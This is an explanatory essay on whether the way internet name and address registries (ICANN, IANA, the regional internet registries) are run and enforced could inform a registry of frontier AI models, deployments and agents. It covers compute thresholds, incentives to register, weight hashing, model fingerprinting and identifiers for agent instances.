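# Could internet naming and address registries inform a registry of frontier AI deployments?

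## How internet names and addresses are registered, and what an AI registry would list

The internet depends on shared records of who holds each domain name, such as icann.org, and who holds each block of IP addresses, the numbers computers use to send data to one another. An authoritative record of this kind is called a registry, and so is the body that keeps it. Private organisations run most of the internet's registries under contracts with one another, without a treaty.

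Governments and researchers want to keep track of the most capable AI systems, and internet name and address registries are a rare working example of a global record that no state runs. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech and a long-time participant in internet governance, draws the comparison at the end of his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* reports that Mueller thinks the internet's experience favours trying self-regulation or new transnational bodies for AI before national controls. His argument is about AI governance in general, and whether it applies to a registry of AI systems depends on what the internet's registries record and how they record it.

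### A domain name, from purchase to lookup

A charity that wants a name ending in .org has to go through a registrar, as ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* explain. A registrar is a company accredited by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, to enter names in a registry for customers. The charity cannot buy the name from ICANN itself. Once the name is registered, the charity is the registrant, the party whose name is on the entry. Accreditation lets a registrar operate on certain conditions, and ICANN can withdraw it.

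The registrar checks with the registry for .org that nobody else holds the name. If the name is free, the registrar submits the order and the registry adds an entry with the name, the registrar, the expiry date and the charity's name servers (the machines that hold the technical records for that name). Each ending has a single registry, and many registrars compete to sell names in it. Because there is only one record, two charities cannot hold the same name. The charity gets the name for a fixed term and must renew it to keep it. Many registrants don't renew. Among the ten largest generic endings, recent renewal rates range from 78.7% for .net to 14.2% for .shop, according to DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026).

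The root zone, one level up, lists who runs each ending. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the system's central record-keeping function, which ICANN performs through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). According to IANA's *Root Zone Management*, its work on the root zone consists of assigning a manager to each ending, recording the technical data and publishing a database of the managers. The Public Interest Registry (PIR), for example, manages .org.

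Now someone types the charity's name into a browser. The browser passes it to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider or a company such as Google usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer in storage, it works through the name from right to left:

1. It sends a query to a root server, which returns the addresses of the name servers for .org.
2. It queries one of those, which returns the addresses of the charity's own name servers.
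3. It queries one of those, which returns an IP address, and the browser connects to it.

PIR's *A Domain Insider's Guide to the Industry* uses PIR's own site as an example, with www.pir.org leading to 97.107.141.235. This is a lookup, which in the rest of this comparison means consulting a registry before connecting, buying or trusting. Resolvers store answers for a while, so most visits to a website never involve the root servers, and a change in the registry can take hours or longer to reach everyone.

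Several organizations share control of the root zone, the top-level list. APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes their roles. ICANN's policy forums decide which endings exist. PTI and Verisign, the company that runs .com, handle changes to the records, and Verisign produces the finished file under an agreement with ICANN. Independent root server operators then publish the file and answer queries. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who was in effect IANA in the late 1980s, chose the early operators informally, without contracts or payment. There are thirteen named root servers because only thirteen names and addresses would fit in a 512-byte reply, the largest that every machine was guaranteed to be able to receive. Each name now refers to many machines around the world that share one address.

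The operators still pay their own costs, and nobody has settled how to add or remove one. The APNIC post argues that this has gone on too long and that more committees are unlikely to help. It proposes working around the problem by having each resolver keep a full copy of the root zone and check it against a cryptographic digest in the file, as some large resolvers already do. This check removes the need to trust whoever delivered the copy, but not the need to trust whoever decided what went into it.

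### A block of addresses, from IANA to the routes

IANA allocates large blocks of IP addresses to five regional internet registries (RIRs): ARIN for North America, RIPE NCC for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, APNIC for the Asia-Pacific region, LACNIC for Latin America and the Caribbean, and AFRINIC for Africa. The Number Resource Organization (NRO) coordinates the RIRs. Its August 2025 draft *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* requires each region to be large and multinational, with no overlap between regions.

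An RIR allocates smaller blocks to network operators such as internet providers, which assign individual addresses to their customers. Some regions also have national registries between the RIR and the operators. The RIR also gives each network an autonomous system number, which identifies the network, and keeps a public directory of who holds which addresses and numbers. IPv4 addresses, the older type, are scarce because there are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion).

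Suppose an operator receives the block 203.0.113.0/24, which is reserved for use in examples. The "/24" means that the first 24 of the address's 32 bits are fixed, leaving 8 free bits and so 2⁸ = 256 addresses. To receive traffic, the operator needs more than an entry in the RIR's directory. Its routers must also announce to neighbouring networks that data for those addresses should go to its autonomous system number. The neighbours repeat the announcement to their own neighbours, each adding its own number to the path, until networks around the world have a route to the block.

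Each network decides which announcements to accept. Address holders create signed records through their RIR that state which network may announce which block. Many networks check announcements against these records and drop any that conflict. The RIR doesn't carry or block traffic itself, so its records affect routing through the thousands of networks that choose to act on them.

Operators get addresses from the RIR directly or through a provider, without the layer of competing retailers that exists for names. An RIR's members elect its board. Each region makes its own allocation policy in open meetings and on mailing lists. A policy becomes global only if it requires action from IANA or another part of ICANN and all five regions agree to it, as the trade outlet BTW Media explains in an analysis of ICANN's budget. ICANN's board then has a limited power to send it back.

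### ICANN, its income and its contracts

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit with about 450 staff. The US government set it up in 1998 to replace the informal system that technical researchers had run, and gave up oversight of it in 2016. Businesses, engineers, civil society groups, individuals and governments help make its policy, with governments taking part mainly through an advisory committee. ICANN describes itself as "not the Internet content police", and registration records fit that description. They show who holds a name and where it points, but not what the holder publishes there.

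Nearly all of ICANN's money comes from people who buy domain names. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) budgets $165 million in funding for the fiscal year that began in July 2026. BTW Media calculates that 98.1% of this comes from fees on the registries and registrars of generic endings, such as .com and .org, which do not belong to a country. Country-code registries contribute $2.1 million and the five RIRs together contribute $0.8 million. For each year that a customer registers or renews a generic name, the registry normally owes ICANN 25.8 cents and the registrar 20 cents, so the charity's .org name brings in about 46 cents a year. The registrars vote on their share and approved the current rate in July 2026, according to an ICANN notice (Fessenden, 2026).

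The budget for keeping the central records (the IANA functions) is $11.9 million, about 7% of ICANN's operating funding.

A chain of contracts links these organizations. The charity has a contract with its registrar, which has one with the .org registry and another with ICANN that sets out the registrar's duties. The registry also has a contract with ICANN. Anyone who wins a new ending in the current application round will have to sign the latest version, which CADE's *ICANN approves standard contract for new domain operators in 2026 round* describes as a rulebook for running a domain ending. On the numbers side, the five RIRs have had a service agreement with ICANN since October 2016. It renews every five years unless one side gives notice. If it ends, the RIRs may pick someone else to do IANA's job for them, though switching would be slow and expensive.

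The root server operators developed outside this chain. Many country-code registries have only a loose written arrangement with ICANN, or none, and answer mainly to their own governments and local users. The system has still worked for decades, which suggests that its stability depends a good deal on contracts and partly on habit.

The domain name system is also large. The latest total is 411.6 million registered names, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026*. These names sit under a little over 1,400 top-level domains. The Wikipedia article *List of Internet top-level domains* lists 1,593 in IANA's database as of February 2026, but 156 of those no longer had a manager and 11 were tests. DNIB's counts of 316 country-code endings and 1,265 generic ones also add up to nearly 1,600, but the generic figure seems to include endings that no longer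 work. The lower total also fits an earlier ICANN forecast of about 1,100 generic registries, reported by cctld.ru, the site of Russia's country-code registry. The number of top-level domains will probably rise, since ICANN opened a round for new endings in April 2026 and planned for 2,000 applications.

Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half* puts the number of accredited registrars at about 2,450, a figure from an earlier draft of ICANN's budget. There are fewer independent businesses than that, because a few companies hold hundreds of accreditations each to improve their chances of registering valuable names when they expire. There are still only five regional internet registries (RIRs).

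### Models, compute and deployments

A registry for AI would need an equally definite idea of what it lists, and the vocabulary is less settled.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so several laws use the amount of computation that went into training the model as a stand-in. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" class above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, draws its line at 10²⁶. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

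C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵. A registry would list this model if it used the European threshold but not if it used the Californian one.

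Compute can mean the chips that train and run models or the operations those chips perform. A registry could record a chip's owner and location, and an inspector could in principle go and find it. An operation is over in an instant, and its only trace is in the logs of whoever ran the machine.

An agent is a model that acts through tools. A program around the model gives it access to tools such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment system. The model requests the use of a tool, the program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. Thousands of agents can run on the same model at once, for different customers and with different permissions, so a list of models would give little information about how many agents exist or what they have access to.

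A model can be deployed, or put to use, in three main ways. In a hosted deployment, the model stays on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can see the traffic, change the model and cut a customer off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's files, and anyone can download, copy, modify and run them. The developer then can't recall the copies or reliably tell who is using the model. An internal deployment runs only inside the company, for instance to write code or help with research on the next model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. A single model can be deployed in all three ways, first internally, then as a hosted service and later as open weights.

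An AI registry could therefore list models, compute or deployments. Models, which most people have in mind, have no close counterpart in the internet's registries, which record names and numbers but not the software behind them. Compute looks more like an address block, a limited resource that identifiable organisations hold in large quantities. A hosted deployment most resembles a domain name, since it has an operator and a public point of access. Open-weights deployments may have thousands of operators unknown to the developer, and internal deployments have no point of access that an outsider could look up.

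## What makes a registry binding

People use the word "registry" for three arrangements that work differently. The first is a list that anyone can read to find out what exists and who is responsible, but an activity missing from the list can carry on. The second is a licence, which makes the activity illegal for anyone without one, though an authority still has to find and punish those who go ahead anyway. The third is a lookup, which is part of the activity itself because other people's machines consult the record to connect, and the connection fails if there is no entry.

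Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, separate registration from licensing. They want developers to report the size, training methods, data and known capabilities of large models to governments in confidence, with no further requirements at first. Licences, like those lawyers, hospitals and stockbrokers already need, might follow for particular uses such as managing a power grid. Their registry is a little more than a list because they would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model.

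The domain name system is a lookup, so visitors can't reach a website by name if it has no domain name. Running such a site is legal, and no inspector looks for them.

### Why everyone uses the same root

People share names in links, emails and advertisements, so a name has to lead to the same place for everyone who receives it. The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that oversees the internet's technical design, explained in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that with several public roots, two people with different internet providers could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. Their software couldn't detect the problem, because the DNS gives programs no way to find conflicting entries and choose between them, and a program accepts the first answer it gets. The board concluded that a single root is a technical requirement.

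The DNS has a weak point because a resolver can't use it to find the root servers, whose addresses it needs before it can look anything up. Those addresses come from outside the DNS, usually from a file supplied with the resolver's software. In effect, whoever runs a resolver chooses which root to trust, and no network rule forces that choice. APNIC's *DNS evolution* (2022) therefore attributes the single root to peer pressure. Every packet of internet traffic carries IP addresses, but names are an added convenience, and several name systems could in theory exist side by side.

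Mueller (2001), in *Competing DNS Roots*, explains in economic terms why users stay with the existing root. A name system has a network externality: it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A new root has no users, so its names are nearly worthless and nobody has a reason to switch to it. Mueller considered this the only real barrier to competition. He thought a company as large as Microsoft or America Online could overcome this barrier, as could a government with a large population that communicates mostly with itself.

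Smaller challengers have not displaced the established root. In the late 1990s AlterNIC offered a few dozen extra endings at half the incumbent's price, and its operator, Eugene Kashpureff, was later convicted on charges relating to wire fraud. OpenNIC still operates but has few users. Some newer systems keep their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central record-keeper. APNIC counted 2.6 million names at Unstoppable Domains and about 7 million at Handshake, two of these systems. Both let buyers register endings that may conflict with the established root or with each other, and the names work only for people who have set up their devices or software to find them. A profitable alternative would also attract copycats, who could sell the same names again, according to an article in ACM Queue.

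A registry is binding to the extent that its relying parties, the people and companies that act on its records, reject whatever it doesn't list. For domain names, the relying parties are the operators of resolvers and everyone who relies on those resolvers when typing a name or clicking on a link.

### The argument for an AI registry

The case for copying the internet's registries has three premises and a conclusion:

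1. Internet registries bind people worldwide without a treaty.
2. They do so through identifiers, accreditation and revocation.
3. AI systems can be given all three.
4. So a registry of AI systems could bind people worldwide too.

The history mostly supports the claim about treaties. Mueller told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the Clinton administration wanted to keep the internet away from both national regulators and intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. It preferred a global system based on contracts, which led to ICANN. Georgia Tech credits this arrangement with largely shielding the internet from national and geopolitical pressure. But the United States government backed the arrangement for its first eighteen years. Mueller says the United States kept that role for so long because few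 people trusted ICANN to do the right thing.

Perhaps holders stay in a registry because names must be unique and everyone looks them up in the same place, and identifiers, accreditation and revocation work only because of that. Country-code registries are a good test, since most have an identifier and a place in the root zone without any accreditation. Bruce Tonkin, a long-time participant in ICANN, wrote on one of its mailing lists that all but about five country-code managers have no contract with it. According to Afnic, which runs .fr, ICANN's policies do not bind country-code registries as they bind generic ones. A guideline from ICANN (2025) confirms that country-code managers' payments to it are voluntary, and Domain Incite notes that Anguilla, which holds the .ai ending, has historically paid nothing.

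Yet these registries maintain their relationship with ICANN. A working group of the ccNSO (2025), their forum within ICANN, gave the upkeep of their root zone records as an example of what matters to them about that relationship.

New.net, by contrast, ran an alternative root and sold names under its own domain endings around 2001. It could presumably have removed a name for breaking its rules, but few resolvers consulted its root, so the customer would have lost little.

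Accreditation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to keep holders in. It does explain how ICANN gets generic registries and registrars to accept duties. They sign long contracts because they want a place in the one root that everybody uses. Mueller argued in 2001 that ICANN could impose its policies only as long as its root stayed exclusive. If ICANN recognised a rival root as an equal, a registry that disliked ICANN's terms could go there instead and still reach everyone. Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president at the time, defended exclusivity on other grounds. In *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS*, he called ICANN's commitment to a single root a public trust and ruled out support for several roots except in carefully defined experiments.

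Whether AI systems can have identifiers, accreditation and revocation depends on what counts as an AI system. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that "AI" is a loose label for applications of computing, not something separate enough to govern. These applications depend on chips, networks, data and software, so governing AI would mean governing all of those. This is a serious objection to a registry of AI in general, but it has less force against a registry of hosted services, or of models trained above a set amount of compute, because an official could at least count those.

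Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people can use an AI model without consulting a registry of models and would lose nothing technically if two registries disagreed about it. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) applies a standard description of the internet to AI, with a layer of infrastructure, a "logical" layer of protocols and software, and a social layer of uses. It notes that the internet's logical layer is made up of shared open standards, while a few companies' proprietary models dominate AI's. Models from different companies can work without following any common standard.

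A shared lookup could develop for AI agents if agents from many companies have to find and identify one another, because they will need names that mean the same thing to all of them. Sabbah and Uziel mention new protocols for connecting AI systems, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol.

### McElroy's questions and Mok's answer

Two long-time participants in internet governance argued over the comparison in early 2026. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, who runs a search-marketing agency, pointed out that ICANN manages a root that has to be unique, whereas "AI has no root". He asked whether this made AI harder or easier to govern, and whether AI companies that don't need common standards would have any use for technical governance. He thought ICANN had ignored people who had already created new domain endings on other roots, and he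 feared that AI governance would repeat this mistake.

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, replied in March in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He thought ICANN arose in unusually good conditions. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and a community of engineers was ready to take it on. Names had to be unique, so there was something to charge for, and the fees paid for the institution. People at the time also wanted "one world, one Internet", but Mok doubted that any sane person now wants "one world, one AI". Users and most governments want more competition and choice, and many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures.

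This is a weaker argument against a registry than it seems, because a single registry doesn't require a single AI, any more than the single root requires a single website. Countries with dozens of competing car makers still keep one register of number plates. But Mok's point applies to the relying parties. A shared root gives everyone on the internet a reason to want the same answer, and users of competing AI models have no such reason. Governments that value AI sovereignty would probably prefer their own registries, and nothing would break if they had them.

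Mok accepted that an imperfect analogy can still teach something, and the lesson he drew from this one was about power. ICANN makes decisions from the bottom up and included civil society from the start, and he sees nothing like that in AI governance. After Sophia Bekele, a critic of ICANN, read him as recommending it as a model, he wrote in a comment that he had said it was not one.

Other comparisons have mostly examined institutions other than ICANN. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) consider the international bodies for nuclear energy, particle physics, civil aviation and climate science, and conclude that none could simply be copied. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) covers the same four along with several financial bodies, and recommends asking which functions AI needs rather than which institution it most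 resembles. Neither includes ICANN as a case study, but Microsoft's advice suits it well, because keeping names unique is a separate function from imposing duties on their holders, and AI governance has much more use for the duties.

### When it pays to be listed

The difference between a lookup and a legal requirement is easier to see in symbols. Let V be the value to a holder of being reachable through the registry, and c the cost of the duties that come with an entry. The holder stays in a lookup registry if

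V > c

For a registry that relies on a statute, let p be the chance that the authorities detect an unregistered operator and F the penalty. The operator joins if

p × F > c

When names have to be looked up in a registry, an unlisted name stops working automatically, without anyone having to investigate. Enforcing a statute requires someone to find the operator, prove the case and collect the fine, so the chance of a penalty may be small for a foreign company or a model that its developer uses only internally. A domain name also costs little. Mueller put the price at $20 to $50 a year in 2001, very little compared with the other costs of running a website.

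V depends on how many relying parties check the registry. Suppose a service is worth v to its operator, and a share s of that value comes from parties who refuse to deal with anyone unlisted. Then V = s × v. For an ordinary website s is close to 1, and for a name in an alternative root it is close to 0. For a new AI registry, s would also start near 0.

A registry can also offer a benefit, b, to those who join. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for a tiered register of AI agents, in which a standard registration would bring legal protections for the company that deploys the agent. Together these give

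s × v + p × F + b > c

In an invented example, a hosted model is worth $50 million a year to its developer, and registration duties cost $2 million a year. If the fine for not registering is $10 million and the yearly chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $1 million a year, so the developer does better to stay out. If customers who account for 5% of the model's value also refuse to use anything unregistered, staying out costs another $2.5 million a year, which is more than the duties cost even without the fine. This calculation leaves out reputation and assumes the developer cares only about expected cost, but it suggests that a fairly small group of determined customers could give developers more reason to register than a weakly enforced law would.

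When the gap between V and c is large, a registry can add duties or raise prices before anyone leaves. Mueller blamed the rival roots of 2001 on ICANN's slowness in approving new domain endings. ICANN had authorised only seven, after expensive negotiations, and companies that couldn't get into the main root had less to lose by trying another.

### Deleting two entries

If the .org registry deletes the charity's name, the .org name servers stop returning the addresses of the charity's own name servers. Once resolvers' cached answers expire, browsers show an error, email to the charity's addresses fails, and programs can't reach the charity's systems by name. A registry can get the same effect without deleting the name by setting its status to serverHold. Identity Digital's *Server Status Codes are Set by Your Domain's Registry* lists this as a status under which a name will not resolve. The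 charity's web server keeps running, and the charity can buy another name and tell its supporters about it.

Suppose an AI registry deletes the entry for a company's hosted model. A customer's program looks up the company's domain name in the DNS, connects to the IP address, sends its account key and a request, and receives the model's reply. None of these steps uses the AI registry, so the program keeps working. The deletion has an effect only when somebody acts on it. If a cloud provider shuts down the servers, everyone loses the service. If an app store removes the app, people can still use the model through a browser, and if one bank cancels its contract, only that bank is affected. Copies of open weights would keep running in any case.

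The company would suffer much more from losing its domain name than from losing its entry in the AI registry. The Agent Community Foundation is trying to make use of this with .agent, a proposed domain ending for AI agents that deal with the public. In August it reported that it had applied to ICANN to run .agent, with endorsements from Hugging Face, Replit and others (Agent Community Foundation, 2026). Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and an adviser to the foundation, explains the plan in *Know your .agent!* (Dyson, 2026). She calls her reaction to ICANN as a model for AI governance "complicated", because ICANN provides useful infrastructure but leaves most of the rules to each registry. She sees this as an opening for the .agent registry to verify who is behind each agent, and she would also require liability insurance. An agent that broke the rules could lose its name, which would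 then stop resolving.

This would give an AI registry a real lookup from the first day, but nobody has to use .agent. An operator who lost a .agent name could put the same agent under .com, and the loss would matter only to customers who insisted on .agent. Dyson herself expects large business customers to rely on their own security checks and direct contracts.

### Who could be made to look

Cloud providers have the most power to enforce an AI registry, since a model can't run without chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make sure these companies verify who their clients are, as banks do. A provider that already checks the client could check the model's registration too. However, some of the largest providers would be checking themselves. Sabbah and Uziel note that Amazon, Microsoft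 and Google host their own models, and that frontier AI companies are trying to acquire their own computing and energy supplies to depend less on others.

App stores already review software before they offer it, so they could easily add another check, but it would miss customers who connect to a model directly. Payment firms also screen their clients and could cut off a company's income. However, their screening covers the merchant rather than the model, and they could not stop a model that is free.

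Business customers are numerous and harder to organise, but many already ask suppliers for certificates and audits. They would have a reason to ask for proof of registration if the law barred them from using unregistered models, or if an insurer refused to cover losses caused by unregistered systems. Dyson would trust the judgment of an insurance company with money at risk over that of a marketing firm.

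Mark Datysgeld, who commented on McElroy's article, thinks it unlikely that any such chokepoint would be tight enough to stop people from going around it. He accepts that governments can influence who operates at scale through official channels. That influence may be most of what a registry of frontier models needs. Somewhat encouragingly, many networks choose to check the signed routing records in the internet's address registries, because a false route can send their own customers' traffic to the wrong place.

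*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the scheme closest to a true lookup. Registration ties an agent to a legally responsible person and to documents that define what the agent may do, and each party's software checks those documents before the agent acts. An agent without valid documents would fail the check, much as an unlisted name fails to resolve. But a company gains little by installing the software until the companies it deals with have installed it too, a problem the alternative roots also had.

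## What an AI identifier would attach to

A bank that checks an agent's registration needs to know that the entry belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Domain names rarely raise this problem, because a name exists only as an entry in a registry. Models and agents exist before anyone registers them, and people can copy, alter and combine them afterwards.

An AI identifier should have four properties. No two things should share it, and it should keep referring to the same thing for as long as people rely on it. Everyone should agree on what it attaches to (its bearer). Anyone who receives it should be able to check that the party presenting it has a right to it.

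*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines uniqueness formally. Take a set of agents E and an attribute i, such as a serial number. The attribute is an identifier if every agent in E has a value for it and

i(x₁) ≠ i(x₂) for any two different agents x₁ and x₂

An attribute that two agents can share is only a partial identifier, which narrows the search as a surname does.

A domain name is unique within the shared root, but it doesn't always persist. If the registrant lets it lapse, someone else can register it and receive visitors from the old links. The name attaches to the registrant, not the website, so the registrant can replace its servers and rewrite every page without changing the name. Control of the name is easy to check because a certificate authority issues a TLS certificate to whoever controls it, and browsers verify the certificate automatically. But the certificate only proves control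 of the domain, as Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DNS*, and contains nothing about the code or behaviour of an agent operating there.

IP addresses are less reliable identifiers because many machines can share one, as happens with the DNS root servers, and a provider may give a customer a different address next week. An address is clearly tied to the network that holds the block of addresses it belongs to. Signed routing records let other networks check who may announce that block, but they don't show which machine or person sent a message.

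A unique, persistent identifier also needs a way to verify that whoever presents it is its holder. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ORCID numbers. Each number identifies one researcher, but there is no reliable way to verify that the person quoting it is that researcher.

### Six possible bearers

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated to it. They argue that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. A registry could also list developers or hosted services, so an identifier could attach to at least six kinds of things.

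| Bearer | Example | What ends or changes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Merger or closure | Anyone, through company records |
| Model family | Claude Haiku | The developer's choice of names | Researchers, roughly, from its outputs |
| Weights file | One release of Llama 3.1 | Any edit to the file | Anyone who has the file |
| Hosted service | A chatbot at a web address | The operator closes or moves it | Anyone for the address, but only the operator for the model behind it |
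| Running instance | One user's chat session | The end of the session | The operator, from its logs |
| Agent | A shopping assistant with its own instructions, memory and tools | No agreed point | Mostly its operator |

A developer is the easiest to identify and the only one of the six that a court can always fine. But it may have dozens of models, and somebody else operates the ones with open weights. A model family's name is closer to a brand, since the developer can give a new model the old name.

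Agents are the hardest to identify. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats an agent's identity, its memory and its "body" of policies and procedures as separate from the model, which the operator can replace. On this view, a shopping assistant that switches from one company's model to another's is still the same assistant, much as the charity's website remains the charity's when it changes servers. That would suit customers, who mainly want to know whom they are dealing with. A safety regulator would probably want a new entry after the switch, because any tests of the old model no longer apply.

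Many operators don't yet distinguish between their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When several agents use one key, a log of key use can't show which one acted.

### Why a hash is exact and fragile

The weights file seems a good candidate for an identifier, because a cryptographic hash can name it exactly. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit digests. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Anyone who downloads a model can compare its digest with the registry's, without trusting whoever supplied the copy.

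The same function can't recognise a near-copy. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, and the new digest bears no visible relation to the old one. Someone could add a tiny amount to a single parameter of Llama 3.1 and get a model that behaves the same but matches no entry. Saving the file in another format has the same effect. Anyone able to make either change could therefore evade a registry that banned models by their hashes.

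A matching weight hash also doesn't prove that two agents are the same. Agents from the same release share that hash even if one tutors children and the other writes fraudulent emails, which is why *Who is the 'I' in AI?* counts it as a partial identifier. Customers of a hosted service never receive the weights file, so they can't compute the hash themselves and have to take the operator's word for it.

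Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can change a model's behaviour a great deal. One popular method, LoRA, can leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small extra file. The hash of the main file then still matches the registry even though the model in use behaves differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers signal material changes such as fine-tuning, and that these signals trigger a fresh check of the agent's credentials. This makes sense for a hosted model, but the original developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know when it has been fine-tuned.

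Compression causes the opposite problem. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. This changes the digest completely, but the model behaves much as before and most people would call it the same one.

A registry could handle both cases by giving each version its own entry and a link to its parent. Investigators who found a dangerous flaw in the parent could then trace the versions that might have inherited it. This works only if people declare the parent, so the registry would need a way to test parentage when they don't.

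### What fingerprints can establish

Researchers have made good progress on that test where they have access to a model's internals. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity linked to turning down requests. The method matched all 76 modified models, including quantized and merged ones, to the correct base family out of six. The average similarity between eight independently trained models was less than 0.01. Each modified model's true family was always among the six, which a registry could not count on, but the low similarity between unrelated models suggests that the method could also detect when a model's parent is missing from the list.

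Developers can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its implanted fingerprints remained after quantization and, in most of the models, after fine-tuning on other data.

Identifying a model from its text alone is harder. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each one. With eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 56% after the researchers had another model paraphrase the answers and removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation. Related models were harder to tell apart. With two sizes of Llama 3.1, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

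An auditor could still get a good result from these weak signals by asking many questions. If the classifier's errors were independent across answers, the majority verdict over 101 answers would be right about 99% of the time, compared with 61% for a single answer. Someone who has received only one suspicious message can't do this. The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of eight models, so it would name one of them even if a ninth had written the text.

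A distilled model, or "student", is trained on the outputs of another model, its "teacher". The student may contain none of the teacher's weights, so comparing their files could show no connection. Modarres and colleagues could tell students from teachers with 75% accuracy for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and almost 100% for a Mistral pair. This is evidence that a student's writing differs from its teacher's, which supports giving the student a separate entry, but it doesn't identify the teacher.

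*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) addresses that second problem for models that handle images as well as text. It measures how much confidence each candidate teacher assigns to the suspect model's outputs, compares this with reference models, and applies a statistical test. The investigator needs questions similar to those used in the distillation and may have to guess what they were. A registry could open an inquiry based on such a result, but it would be weak evidence for deleting an entry.

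### Services that switch models and agents that start others

A hosted service can use several models under one name. Chan and colleagues note that ChatGPT could run on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. An operator might send easy requests to a cheaper model without telling anyone. The service's identifier would still be correct, but a registry entry naming the model would be wrong for some requests. Auditors could look for the switch with fingerprints, but *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that the service could spoof them. The operator could sign each reply with the name of the model that produced it. If the name were false, the signature would be evidence against the operator later, but the customer would still have to trust the operator when the reply arrived.

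Agents that start other agents make the chain of responsibility longer. Suppose a traveller's agent delegates the hotel booking to a second agent, which starts a third to compare prices. The hotel's website deals only with the third, which may exist for only a few seconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a record that identifies the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the limits and duration of its authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct what it did.

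Each step should also narrow the permissions and never widen them. If S₀ is the set of actions that the traveller allowed, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets passed on to the second and third agents, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

An agent with permission to spend $500 could let another spend $200 but not $600. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for general use that would let the hotel verify such a chain of permissions back to the traveller. No widely used token carries the whole chain in a form that others can check. Services also have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so two companies might both write "travel" and mean different things.

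### IDs for instances

Chan and colleagues would attach the identifier to the instance, roughly one user's chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history as well as facts about all planes of its type. Even regenerating a reply creates a new instance. This is very fine-grained, but two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if a user has given one of them harmful instructions or an attacker has hijacked it.

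The proposed ID contains a unique string and attributes such as the deployer's name, safety certificates, past incidents and links to any instances that created the one being identified. If one instance starts a hundred others to carry out an influence campaign, an investigator could follow the links back to the first. Some attributes would be visible only to certain parties, so a website might see the certificates while only the authorities could see who the user was.

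The company that runs the model would issue the ID. Websites, users and other agents would check it, and they would have to guard against three attacks. An attacker might alter the ID in transit, which ordinary web encryption prevents. An attacker might invent an ID and claim that a reputable company issued it, which a digital signature would expose. An attacker might also copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different instance. To prevent this, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to what the instance sends. Chan and colleagues suggest C2PA, a standard for proving the origin of digital content, as a possible basis for this.

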